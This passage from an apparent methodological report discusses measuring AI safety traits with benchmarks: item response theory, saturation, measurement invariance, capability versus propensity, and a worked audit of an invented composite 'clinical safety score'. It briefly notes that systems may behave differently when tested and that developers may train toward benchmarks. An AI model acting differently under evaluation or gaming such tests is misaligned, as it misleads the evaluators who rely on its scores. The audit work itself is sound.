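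Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, object that estimates from item response theory shift when analysts add stronger or weaker systems to the panel. They argue that a system's capability can't depend on which other systems were tested. They also consider the method circular when analysts use it without a theory of the task, because a "difficult" item then just means one that many systems failed.

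They compare this to taking the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips eight indicators into the cup, including tubes of unknown liquid, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands. If five react, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5 per cent. That figure would rise with the real temperature, but it would also depend on the choice of indicators.

When the item response model is correct, adding systems to the panel only shifts and stretches the scale. Fixing the scale on one benchmark, as Ho and colleagues did with WinoGrande, undoes this, so the objection about panels is too strong in this case. Voudouris and colleagues themselves accept that the method works well when a theory predicts which items should be hard. A new panel that produces different factors is a more serious problem, because rescaling cannot correct for it.

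Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, found such differences on the Open LLM Leaderboard. For each of the eight most common base models, they ran a principal component analysis on its versions' scores on six capability benchmarks. They kept three components from each analysis and measured the distance between the resulting sets, where 0 means two sets span the same space.

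The distances between five base models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) were at most 0.03. Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B were 0.05 apart, but between 0.23 and 0.36 from those five. The very small Qwen2.5-0.5B was at least 0.28 from every other base model. Jin and colleagues also hid some scores of Qwen2.5-14B versions and predicted them more accurately using only other versions of that model than using the whole leaderboard. Factors from a pooled panel therefore depend partly on how many versions of each base model the panel contains.

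### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when nearly every system gets nearly full marks. Suppose a refusal benchmark has 100 equally difficult items, each with a discrimination of 1, and readiness to refuse has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the panel. If a typical system passes half the items, the scores have a reliability of 0.86 and a loading of 0.93 on readiness to refuse. If a typical system passes 98 per cent, the reliability falls to 0.38 and the loading to 0.62. The analyst can then learn much less from the scores about differences between systems, even though the items and the trait are the same.

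Saturation also makes the relation between trait and score nonlinear. In item response theory, the pass rate rises most steeply at 50 per cent. At 98 per cent it rises about one-thirteenth as steeply, so the same increase in the trait adds far less to the score. An ordinary factor model assumes a linear relation and can't represent this.

An item response model accounts for the bend but can't restore the lost information. If every system passes an item, a lower difficulty estimate always fits slightly better, so no finite estimate is best. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 items because those items had no valid answers or no variation.

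Discrimination is also hard to estimate reliably for items with very little variation. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their panel in half, chose the 25 AdvBench items with the highest estimated discriminations in one half, and re-estimated them in the other. On average, the items kept only 28 per cent of their original estimated discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68 per cent. These priors make the estimates more stable, but part of each estimate then comes from the analyst's assumptions.

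### Measurement invariance across generations

Training can also change what a score means. Suppose the average HarmBench score in an older generation of systems is 0.60 + 0.10η, where η is readiness to refuse. Developers then train their next systems on similar prompts, and the equation becomes 0.80 + 0.04η. A system with η = 0 now scores 0.20 higher on average without being any readier to refuse, and differences in readiness have less effect on the score.

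Measurement invariance means that the equations stay the same across groups, which here are generations of systems. Analysts test it by fitting one model to all the groups and adding restrictions step by step.

| Step | What must be the same in both generations | What the analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which benchmarks load on which factors | The general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the trait relates to other variables |
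| Scalar | Also the intercepts, such as 0.60 above | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Also the residual variances | How precisely the benchmarks measure the trait |

At each step the analyst checks how much worse the model fits, for example with a chi-square test. A common alternative, based on simulations that Gordon Cheung and Roger Rensvold published in 2002, is to accept the restrictions if CFI falls by no more than 0.01. If a step fails, modification indices can help identify the benchmark responsible. The analyst may then let that benchmark's parameters differ between generations and keep the others equal, which is called partial invariance.

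A measurement invariance test can only detect a benchmark that changes differently from the others. Suppose three refusal benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their average scores rise by 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 standard deviations. Readiness to refuse may have risen by 0.5 standard deviations, or it may have stayed the same while developers trained towards all three benchmarks in those proportions. If the third score had risen by 0.80 instead, the test would probably reject scalar invariance, and the analyst would suspect that benchmark. But that conclusion assumes that the other two still measure readiness in the same way.

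Jin and colleagues' comparison of base models is a partial check on the loadings. Among models with at least 7 billion parameters, Llama 3 had nearly the same components as its successor, Llama 3.1, and Qwen2 had nearly the same components as its successor, Qwen2.5. But two sets of components can span the same space even when the loadings differ, and the comparison doesn't cover intercepts.

Training a model towards a benchmark can change what its score means. In the same paper, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B directly on IFEval, a benchmark of instruction following. Its IFEval score rose from 0.12 to 0.50, close to the average of 0.53 for ordinary instruction-tuned versions. But its score on MATH stayed at 0.05, while those versions averaged 0.11. The ordinary versions may also have had some training in mathematics, which could explain part of the gap.

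Safety benchmarks may have changed in a similar way. Desai and colleagues found that refusal benchmarks correlated less negatively with benchmarks of answering harmless requests in newer systems than in older ones. Either the traits have become less opposed or the loadings have changed. An invariance test could help distinguish these explanations, but it would need several benchmarks of each trait and enough independent systems in both generations.

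### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A score may combine what a system can do with what it tends to do. Suppose a benchmark counts how often systems give useful help with a cyberattack. One system can help with 80 per cent of the tasks but is willing to help only 10 per cent of the time. Another can help with only 10 per cent of the tasks but is willing 80 per cent of the time. If ability and willingness are independent, both give useful help in 8 per cent of cases. If both later become able to do every task and their willingness doesn't change, the first will give useful help in 10 per cent of cases and the second in 80 per cent.

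Voudouris and colleagues define a capability by how behaviour changes with the demands of a task, and a propensity by how it changes with incentives. To measure arithmetic capability, for example, an evaluator could vary the number of digits in the problems. To measure a propensity to cause harm, an evaluator could vary whether the prompt presents the harm as justified or suggests that someone is watching. Both approaches keep the system the same and estimate how the probability of a behaviour changes with the circumstances.

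To identify a latent trait, evaluators must choose and measure the relevant circumstances before testing. They must also specify whether they are testing a base model or a complete product with filters, since a model can have a trait that the filters keep from showing. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that there is no mature theory of which circumstances matter for AI systems. Their method makes assumptions about these circumstances explicit, but evaluators still have to supply them.

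Propensities also raise a mathematical problem, because more is not always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give each item an ideal band from l to u and model success as

P(success) = A × σ(a[η − l]) × σ(a[u − η])

Here η is the system's propensity, σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp[−x]), and a sets how sharply the probability of success falls at the edges of the band. The constant A makes the highest probability equal to 1. If u is infinite, more of the trait never lowers the probability of success, and the formula becomes the usual one for capability.

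In one example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 and a 1 per cent chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15. The system's attitude to risk is η, with positive values meaning that it avoids risk, and the ideal band for η runs from −3 to 1. With a basic discrimination of 1, which the method raises slightly for a band of this width, the probability of success is 1 at η = −1, 0.54 at η = 1 and 0.04 at η = 3.

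Suppose the systems in a panel have levels of risk aversion spread evenly on both sides of −1. Success on this item depends entirely on risk aversion, but its correlation with risk aversion is zero because reckless and timid systems both fail. A linear factor model would therefore give the item a loading of zero. The same problem could arise with caution in a benchmark that mixes harmful and harmless requests, since a system can lose marks by being too cautious or not cautious enough.

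Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to estimate each item's band from its text, so the bands don't depend on the panel. They then pushed six families of systems towards either extreme of four propensities, including risk aversion and willingness to answer without knowing the answer. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining them with capabilities predicted it better than either alone. But the test items were made easy so that lack of ability would rarely cause a failure. Separating propensity from capability is likely to be harder on difficult tasks, and any errors GPT-4.1 makes about the bands will affect the estimates.

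*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) proposes a general set of propensities for many tasks, because systems' profiles could not be compared if each problem had its own set.

A score also depends on elicitation, meaning how well the test draws out what a system can or tends to do. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 systems on several wordings of the same questions. For 55 per cent of TruthfulQA questions, the typical system answered correctly under some wordings and incorrectly under others. Chance variation between runs doesn't explain most of this. In a smaller experiment, two answers from Qwen3-8B differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 per cent of the time when it changed.

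Averaging over wordings gives a fairer score but can hide important differences. Suppose one system answers the same half of the questions correctly under every wording, while another answers every question correctly under half the wordings. Both average 50 per cent. If each question is asked in five random wordings, the first system will answer half the questions correctly all five times and the other half never. The second will answer about 97 per cent of questions correctly at least once, but only 3 per cent all five times. Among 118 pairs of systems with nearly equal averages, Faghih and colleagues found that ranking by success on at least one wording and ranking by success on all five gave opposite orders about half the time. Success on at least one wording matters for harmful requests, because an attacker who can rephrase needs only one success.

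Systems may also behave differently when they are being tested. Some of these cases can be detected with statistics that compare a system's answers to individual items with the pattern its overall score predicts.

### Two benchmarks for truthfulness

In the three-factor solution of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, the truthfulness factor depends on only two benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which correlate at 0.52. A factor with two indicators can be identified only if it also correlates with something else in the model, and this one's correlation with refusal strictness is just 0.01.

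Suppose an analyst refits the solution as a confirmatory model in which each benchmark loads only on its own factor, and the factors have a correlation of 0.01. If TruthfulQA has a loading of 0.7 and HarmBench 0.9, their predicted correlation is 0.7 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.006. With 134 systems, the typical error in such a correlation is about 0.09, even if all the systems are independent. The refusal benchmarks therefore provide almost no information about the truthfulness loadings. The only useful equation left is that the two truthfulness loadings multiply to 0.52, which every row of the table satisfies. The last column gives the weights in the resulting factor scores.

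| TruthfulQA loading | Do-Not-Answer loading | Weight of TruthfulQA to Do-Not-Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 12 to 1 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.95 | 1 to 12 |

The choice matters because the truthfulness scores from the top and bottom rows correlate at only 0.63. A system could rank high on truthfulness under one solution and much lower under another, and the correlations couldn't show which ranking was better.

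The refit also could not establish that the factor is a trait. If the factor is unrelated to the other factors, a model that replaces it with a residual correlation of 0.52 between the two benchmarks makes the same predictions. That correlation might come from truthfulness, similar training data or a style of answer that suits both scoring methods.

The contextual-harm benchmarks could help determine the loadings for truthfulness if the two traits were clearly correlated, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't report that correlation. Contextual harm is also measured by only two benchmarks, but its loadings are easier to estimate because it correlates at 0.65 with refusal strictness.

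The strict confirmatory model would also fit badly, because it can't reproduce the correlation of −0.56 between AHB and TruthfulQA. The analyst could let AHB load on truthfulness, let TruthfulQA load on refusal strictness, or let the two benchmarks' residuals correlate. The first change would make AHB correlate negatively with Do-Not-Answer too, while the second would make TruthfulQA correlate negatively with HarmBench. The full table of correlations could therefore help the analyst choose among the three changes.

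Letting AHB load on truthfulness would give that factor a third indicator, which might be enough to identify its loadings. But systems would then score higher on "truthfulness" partly by complying with harmful requests in an unusual style, so the factor would need a different name. The exploratory analysis avoided the shortage of equations by letting every benchmark load on every factor, but the meaning of its factors depends on the rotation.

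### More indicators and deliberate interventions

The simplest remedy is to add another benchmark of truthfulness. Suppose it correlates at 0.50 with TruthfulQA and 0.40 with Do-Not-Answer. The formula for three benchmarks then gives TruthfulQA a squared loading of 0.52 × 0.50 / 0.40 = 0.65, so its loading is 0.81. This estimate is still rough, because with 134 systems sampling error could easily have reduced the 0.40 to 0.33, and the loading would then have been 0.89.

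The new benchmark must also measure the same trait, and its residual must be uncorrelated with those of the other benchmarks. A test of factual knowledge might correlate with TruthfulQA because knowledge raises scores on both, while a test of lying under pressure might not correlate with it at all. The analyst therefore needs to define truthfulness clearly before choosing a third benchmark.

Another remedy is to change the trait deliberately and see how much each score moves. A developer could change a system's instructions or fine-tune it to be more truthful, then retest it. If TruthfulQA rises by 0.3 standard deviations and Do-Not-Answer by 0.2, their loadings should be in the ratio 3 to 2. The loadings must multiply to 0.52, so they are 0.88 and 0.59.

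This works only if the change affects both scores through truthfulness alone. Telling a system to be careful might make it more truthful but also more likely to refuse, and Do-Not-Answer gives higher scores for refusing. The calculation also assumes that changes within one system follow the same pattern as differences between systems, which may be false. But because the experiment compares a system with itself, it avoids many of the problems of using a panel of closely related systems.

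### Comparing base models

Jin and colleagues use differences between base models to identify factors and the effects of one factor on another. They write the scores of systems built on base model k as

z = Aₖz + sₖ

x = Gz

Here x holds the benchmark scores and z the latent capabilities. Aₖ describes how the capabilities affect one another, and sₖ holds independent sources of variation, one for each capability. G links the capabilities to the benchmarks. The effects in Aₖ may differ between base models, but G must be the same for all of them.

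The method begins with independent component analysis, which looks for independent sources behind the scores of each base model's versions. If the sources aren't normally distributed, rotating them makes them dependent on one another, so the method can rule out rotations that ordinary factor analysis can't.

The method then looks for an order in which capabilities affect only those that come later. If such an order exists, the combination of benchmark scores that recovers the source of the first capability is the same for every base model, apart from its scale. The combination for the second capability differs between base models only by scale and some multiple of the first combination, and so on. The software tries every order and keeps the one that comes closest to this pattern.

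The best result used four base models: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. It scored 0.04 on a measure of dependence between the sources, where 0 means complete independence. General problem-solving came first, followed by instruction following and then mathematics. These three factors closely tracked BBH, IFEval and MATH, with R² values of 0.94, 0.90 and 1.00 respectively.

This improves on a factor model that can be rotated freely, but the close match with benchmarks is less impressive than it looks, because Jin and colleagues chose the version of each factor that best matched a benchmark. They had this choice because the method, even under ideal conditions, can't tell a later capability from that capability plus some multiple of an earlier one. They had also excluded three of the eight base models because their components differed, and a fourth because it fitted the causal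 pattern less well. They say their causal conclusions apply only to the remaining four.

The fine-tuning experiment also gives mixed support to the claim that instruction following improves mathematics. Training on IFEval raised MATH scores by 0.05 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.03 for Qwen2.5-14B. Llama-3-8B's score didn't change, and Gemma-2-9B's, which was outside the causal model, fell by 0.01. Ordinary instruction-tuned versions improved more, but their developers may also have trained them on other skills.

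Using this method for refusal and truthfulness would require safety scores for many versions of each of several base models. Developers of closed systems rarely release that many versions. Even with enough data, the results would describe how versions of the same base model differ. A hospital choosing between two developers' systems also needs to know how the base models differ.

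## How to audit a composite safety score

The hospital still has to choose a system, and it will often start from someone else's published composite. An audit checks whether the composite can support that choice. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives ten steps for building an index, from defining the concept to presenting the results. It leaves structural equation modelling and the difference between reflective and formative indicators to a later edition, so the procedure below adds them.

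| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. State the construct and use | The maker's documentation, a named user and a decision | What a higher score should mean, and how much each part should matter | Nobody can name a result that would count against the score |
| 2. Choose reflective or formative | The definition from step 1 | A path diagram | The maker claims a common cause but can't say what it would be |
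| 3. Collect item-level results | Answers, system versions, developers and base models | A table of systems by items, with gaps marked | Scoring the gaps as safe or as unsafe changes the ranking |
| 4. Check orientation and saturation | Pass rates, and the scores of a system that always refuses or always complies | Corrected scores, all with higher meaning safer | A fixed answer beats real systems, or nearly all systems get full marks |
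| 5. Compare rival structures | Scores from most families, with the other families held out | The structure that best predicts the held-out scores | The claimed structure clearly loses |
| 6. Compute effective weights and ωₕ | Nominal weights and the table of covariances | Each part's share of the variance, and the general factor's share | A part meant to matter has a tiny or negative share |
| 7. Test sensitivity | Other weights, formulas, benchmarks and panels | A range of ranks for each system | Reasonable alternatives change the user's decision |
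| 8. Check an outside outcome | Results from another source, and capability scores | Correlations with intervals, before and after adjustment | The composite predicts no better than capability or one of its own parts |

When a composite fails a step, the auditor drops the claim being tested but can continue the audit with a weaker one. For example, a composite that fails step 5 as a measure of one trait may still be a useful index.

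The auditor should finish the first two steps before looking at any correlations, because a pattern is easy to explain once you have seen it. Wang and colleagues wrote down what each of their four agent-safety benchmarks tested before comparing the scores. They later gave seven AI systems neutral descriptions of the benchmarks and asked each system to sort them into "harm blocking" or "risk recognition". Their answers matched the researchers' labels in 27 of 28 cases. This is only a partial check, since the researchers had seen the results when they defined the two categories.

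Stopping rules also work best when the auditor sets them in advance. Wang and colleagues planned to drop one line of testing if a correlation fell below 0.30. The correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.23 when they added systems, and they stopped those tests.

### Six invented benchmarks

Suppose a company publishes the average of six benchmarks as a "clinical safety score". Three test refusal, two test truthfulness and one tests resistance to prompt injection. A hospital wants a system that can answer patients' questions and read their records, and the company says the three properties matter equally. The auditor treats the tests of each property as reflective and the overall score as formative.

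The panel has 200 systems in 40 families of five. If half the variance on each benchmark lies between families, the panel provides about as much information for estimating a correlation as 100 independent systems would. Few answers are missing, and scoring them either way leaves the ranking unchanged, but the auditor can't assume this in general. On one of Wang and colleagues' benchmarks, the share of valid answers ranged from 39 to 100 per cent across systems and correlated at 0.55 with capability, so dropping invalid answers would have affected weak systems most.

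Item-level results matter because category scores can suggest a different structure. Sha and Zhao found that the second principal component of a function-calling benchmark explained 26 per cent of the variance in category scores but only 5 per cent of the variance in answers to individual items.

At step 4, the auditor finds that one truthfulness test counts false answers, so they subtract its score from 100. The test's definition justifies this reversal. Reversing a test only because it correlates negatively with the others would create the reversal problem described earlier. Half the requests in each refusal test are harmless, so a system that always refuses would score 50, below the panel's average of 60. Every benchmark has a standard deviation of 20, and none is saturated.

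Adding harder conditions can sometimes make a saturated test useful again. When Wang and colleagues used a single jailbreak, 11 of 22 systems refused every request. When they averaged over three jailbreaks, no system got full marks, and the adjusted correlation with AgentHarm rose from 0.50 to 0.72.

In the invented panel, the refusal tests correlate with one another at 0.8 and the truthfulness tests at 0.6. Every other correlation is 0.25. The single factor in a one-factor model mostly reflects the refusal tests, and the model predicts a correlation of only 0.09 between the two truthfulness tests. When each model is used to predict the second truthfulness test from the other five scores in the held-out families, the one-factor model explains 8 per cent of the variance and a model with three correlated factors explains 38 per cent. Given these results, the company can no longer claim that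 its score measures a single trait.

The auditor then compares the published average with one that first averages the tests of each property.

| Property | Nominal weight, published | Effective weight, published | Nominal weight, grouped | Effective weight, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, three tests | 50% | 57% | 33% | 33% |
| Truthfulness, two tests | 33% | 30% | 33% | 31% |
| Prompt injection, one test | 17% | 13% | 33% | 36% |

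Grouping brings the score close to the company's stated priorities but doesn't reduce the influence of the general factor. Correlations of 0.25 between properties imply that every test loads 0.5 on whatever the properties share, which gives an ωₕ of 0.51 for the published average and 0.54 for the grouped one. About half the variation in either score therefore comes from this shared part, which might be capability or a disposition to behave safely. As before, three groups are too few to test for a general factor.

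Deciding which tests to group takes judgement as well as statistics. Sha and Zhao suggest flagging pairs of benchmarks that correlate above 0.9 and adding a new benchmark only if its highest correlation with the existing ones is below 0.7. The OECD says strong correlation can signal double counting but warns against relying on it alone. In an e-business readiness index, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website correlated at 0.88, but the two could represent different stages of adoption.

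### How an average can hide a complete failure

In step 7, the auditor recalculates the scores of three leading systems. Each system scores the same on every test of a given property.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 95 | 70 | 80 |
| Truthfulness | 95 | 70 | 60 |
| Prompt injection | 20 | 65 | 62 |
| *Published average* | 82.5 | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| *Average of the three properties* | 70.0 | 68.3 | 67.3 |
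| *Geometric mean of the three properties* | 56.5 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

A comes first on both averages although it resists only a fifth of the attacks. Better weights can't rule out this kind of result. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives a short proof for any weighted average of scores between 0 and 1.

A weighted average can rank a system that fails completely on a critical property above one that does not. Suppose the weights are positive and add up to 1, and the critical property has weight w. A system that scores 0 on that property and 1 on all the others averages 1 − w, while a system that scores b on every property averages b. The first system ranks higher whenever b is above 0 but below 1 − w.

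If w is one-sixth, the first system scores 0.83 and ranks above a system that scores 0.80 on everything. Raising w makes such cases rarer, but they remain possible unless the critical property has all the weight.

### Rules that limit compensation

An average is compensatory, meaning that a good result on one part can make up for a bad result on another. A geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root, allows less compensation. In the OECD's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 and another scores 6 on all four parts. Both average 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

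*Step 6*, a Joint Research Centre training presentation (Caperna, 2018), describes how the European Skills Index takes ordinary averages within dimensions and a geometric mean across them. This suits the invented suite, where tests of the same property are partly interchangeable but the properties are not. However, a geometric mean needs positive scores, so it can't use standardised ones, some of which are negative. It also only partly prevents high scores from making up for a very low one. A system that scores 0.01 on one of six equally weighted parts and 1 on the rest gets 0.46, ahead of a system that scores 0.45 on everything.

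The OECD also describes a fully non-compensatory rule, which compares systems in pairs and gives each system the weights of the properties on which it does better. The final ranking is the order with the most support across all pairs. Under this rule, weights express how important each property is, whereas in an average they set how much of one property makes up for a loss of another. Caperna recommends such voting rules when indicators correlate weakly or negatively, because the rules treat indicators as voters, who are not expected to agree.

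This rule would be a mistake for the hospital. A beats both B and C on refusal and truthfulness, so it wins each comparison by two properties to one and again comes first. The rule counts A's failure on prompt injection as one lost property, however large the gap. Removing one entry can also reorder the rest when ranks are added up. In one of the OECD's examples, removing the last of four countries moves the third-placed country to first.

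A minimum floor addresses the hospital's problem directly. Lonkar proposes that a system should qualify only if the upper confidence bound on its error rate is below a set limit for every critical requirement. The composite may then rank the systems that qualify. Using the bound matters because a short test can miss rare failures. If a system passes n independent items without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is

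1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails none of the 100 items in a safety test, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 per cent. With 300 items, the bound is about 1 per cent. Getting it down to 0.1 per cent takes 2,995 items, and more if many items are variants of the same attack. If the audit sets minimum scores for several components and the auditor wants 95 per cent confidence in all of them together, each one must be tested at a higher confidence level.

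Suppose the injection test has 300 deliberately difficult attacks, and the hospital requires 95 per cent confidence that no more than 40 per cent of such attacks would succeed. A is far over the limit. B fails 35 per cent of the attacks and just qualifies, with an upper bound of 39.8 per cent. C fails 38 per cent, but its upper bound is 43 per cent, so it doesn't qualify. At the same failure rate, C would need a test of about 1,600 attacks to qualify.

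A wider sensitivity test varies several choices at once. The OECD recommends drawing the weights, scaling method, formula and omitted indicator at random, recalculating every rank, and repeating this many times. The auditor can then estimate how much of the variation in a system's rank comes from each choice:

sensitivity to a choice = Var(average rank for each option) / Var(rank)

The averages in the numerator are taken over all the other choices. In the OECD's example of 23 countries, South Korea ranked 5th with an arithmetic mean, 9th with pairwise comparisons and 16th with a geometric mean, all with equal weights. The choice of benchmarks can matter just as much. Sha and Zhao compared the ranking from every set of four benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard with the ranking from all six, and Kendall's τ ranged from 0.76 to 0.94.

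### An outside outcome and a verdict

For step 8, suppose 50 independent systems were tested in hospital trials with dummy patient records. The auditor correlates each score with how well the systems avoided leaks.

| Score | Correlation with avoiding leaks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Published average | 0.32 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Average of the three properties | 0.44 | 0.18 to 0.64 |
| Prompt injection test alone | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

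If capability correlates at 0.30 with the injection score and 0.18 with the outcome, adjusting for it lowers the correlation between the injection score and the outcome only from 0.60 to 0.58. The injection test is therefore the best predictor of leaks in this panel, although its interval overlaps with those of the other tests. The truthfulness tests might be better predictors in a trial that counted false medical advice.

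The published score fails the audit for this hospital's purpose. It combines several traits, gives prompt injection much less influence than the company intended, and ranks an easily attacked system first. The benchmarks are still useful. The auditor recommends publishing a score for each property, applying the injection floor, and ranking the qualifying systems by the average of the three scores. Of the three leading systems, only B qualifies.

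### How many systems an audit needs

The OECD lists seven rules of thumb for the minimum sample size in factor analysis and concludes that the question has no scientific answer. For six benchmarks, one rule would require 18 systems (three per benchmark), another would require 60 (ten per benchmark), and another would require at least 200 regardless of the number of benchmarks.

The number of independent systems needed depends on the question. In the invented suite, about 40 would give an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the one-factor model, because that model is badly wrong. Estimating the general factor precisely takes many more. With the equivalent of 100 independent systems, the 95 per cent interval for the injection test's loading of 0.5 on the general factor runs from about 0.25 to 0.75. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 on either side would take about 650 systems.

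A simulation can give an answer for a particular audit:

1. Write down plausible loadings and factor correlations, preferably from a pilot.
2. Generate many artificial panels of, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 systems, with realistic families, pass rates and missing answers.
3. Fit the planned models to every panel.
4. Record how often the software fails or gives impossible values, how often the intervals contain the true loadings, and how often the test rejects a wrong model.
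5. Repeat with weaker loadings, and choose the smallest panel that performs acceptably in both cases.

The auditor might require 95 per cent intervals that contain the true value about 95 per cent of the time, and an 80 per cent chance of rejecting the main rival model. These figures are conventions, and the reliability of the result depends on how accurate the assumed loadings are.

### What an auditor can do with 20 systems

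With 20 systems, the auditor should usually report correlations with intervals instead of fitting a latent variable model. Even if the systems were independent, the interval around a correlation of 0.8 would run from 0.55 to 0.92, which is enough to show that two refusal tests overlap. The interval around a correlation of 0.25 would run from −0.22 to 0.62, so the auditor could say almost nothing about how different properties relate.

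Leave-one-out checks show whether a result depends on a single system or developer. The auditor recalculates every correlation and ranking with one system removed at a time, then with all of one developer's systems removed at a time. The second check matters more when a few developers supply most of the panel.

Other parts of the audit don't need a large panel, because they describe only the systems at hand. The auditor can still look for scoring errors, calculate effective weights for these 20 systems, vary the benchmark weights and apply floors. If the tests have many items, the places of these particular systems can also be fairly secure, even when the panel is too small to reveal a factor structure. Wang and colleagues split each of their larger tests into random halves and used the agreement between the halves to estimate the reliability of the full test, which was at least 0.96 for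 panels of about 20 systems or more. When they resampled the items, a system in the top quarter stayed there between 79 and 96 per cent of the time.

### What to publish

A profile lists the score for each property separately. It would let the hospital see A's weakness at once, and a user with different priorities could apply different weights. But comparing many systems on many properties is hard, and readers may apply their own weights without noticing. Floors, or minimum scores, shorten the comparison, but someone has to justify each floor, and two systems on either side of it may be almost the same.

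Factor scores correct for noise and shared variation, but they are harder to check and can make a failure look less severe. If the injection test has a reliability of 0.9, the three-factor model estimates A's resistance at 26, compared with the observed 20. About four of the six extra points come from the usual pull towards the average, and two come from A's good results on refusal and truthfulness. Floors should therefore use the observed failures.

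There is still a good case for a single number. A buyer who can choose only one system has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses somehow, and a published formula lets others criticise how that was done. The OECD adds that an index can attract public attention, show progress over time and make people accountable. It also quotes the objection, from those who would stop at separate indicators, that the weights are arbitrary. Publishing a composite alongside its parts partly answers this objection, because readers can recalculate it with different weights.

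Developers have a reason to improve whatever score the maker publishes in the easiest way. Under the invented company's formula, ten more points on all three refusal tests add 5 to the composite, while ten more on prompt injection add 1.7. Under a geometric mean of the three properties, by contrast, raising A's prompt injection score from 20 to 30 would add about 8 points, while raising its refusal score from 95 to 100 would add only 1. Floors give developers a reason to get just above the limit and stop.

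Factor scores are just as vulnerable to this pressure. Developers can see from the weights which benchmark moves the score most, and training on that benchmark can change what the benchmark measures, as in Jin and colleagues' IFEval experiment. Private items and new tests that developers haven't seen make it easier to tell whether a higher score reflects safer behaviour. The score's maker also has to repeat the audit as systems change.
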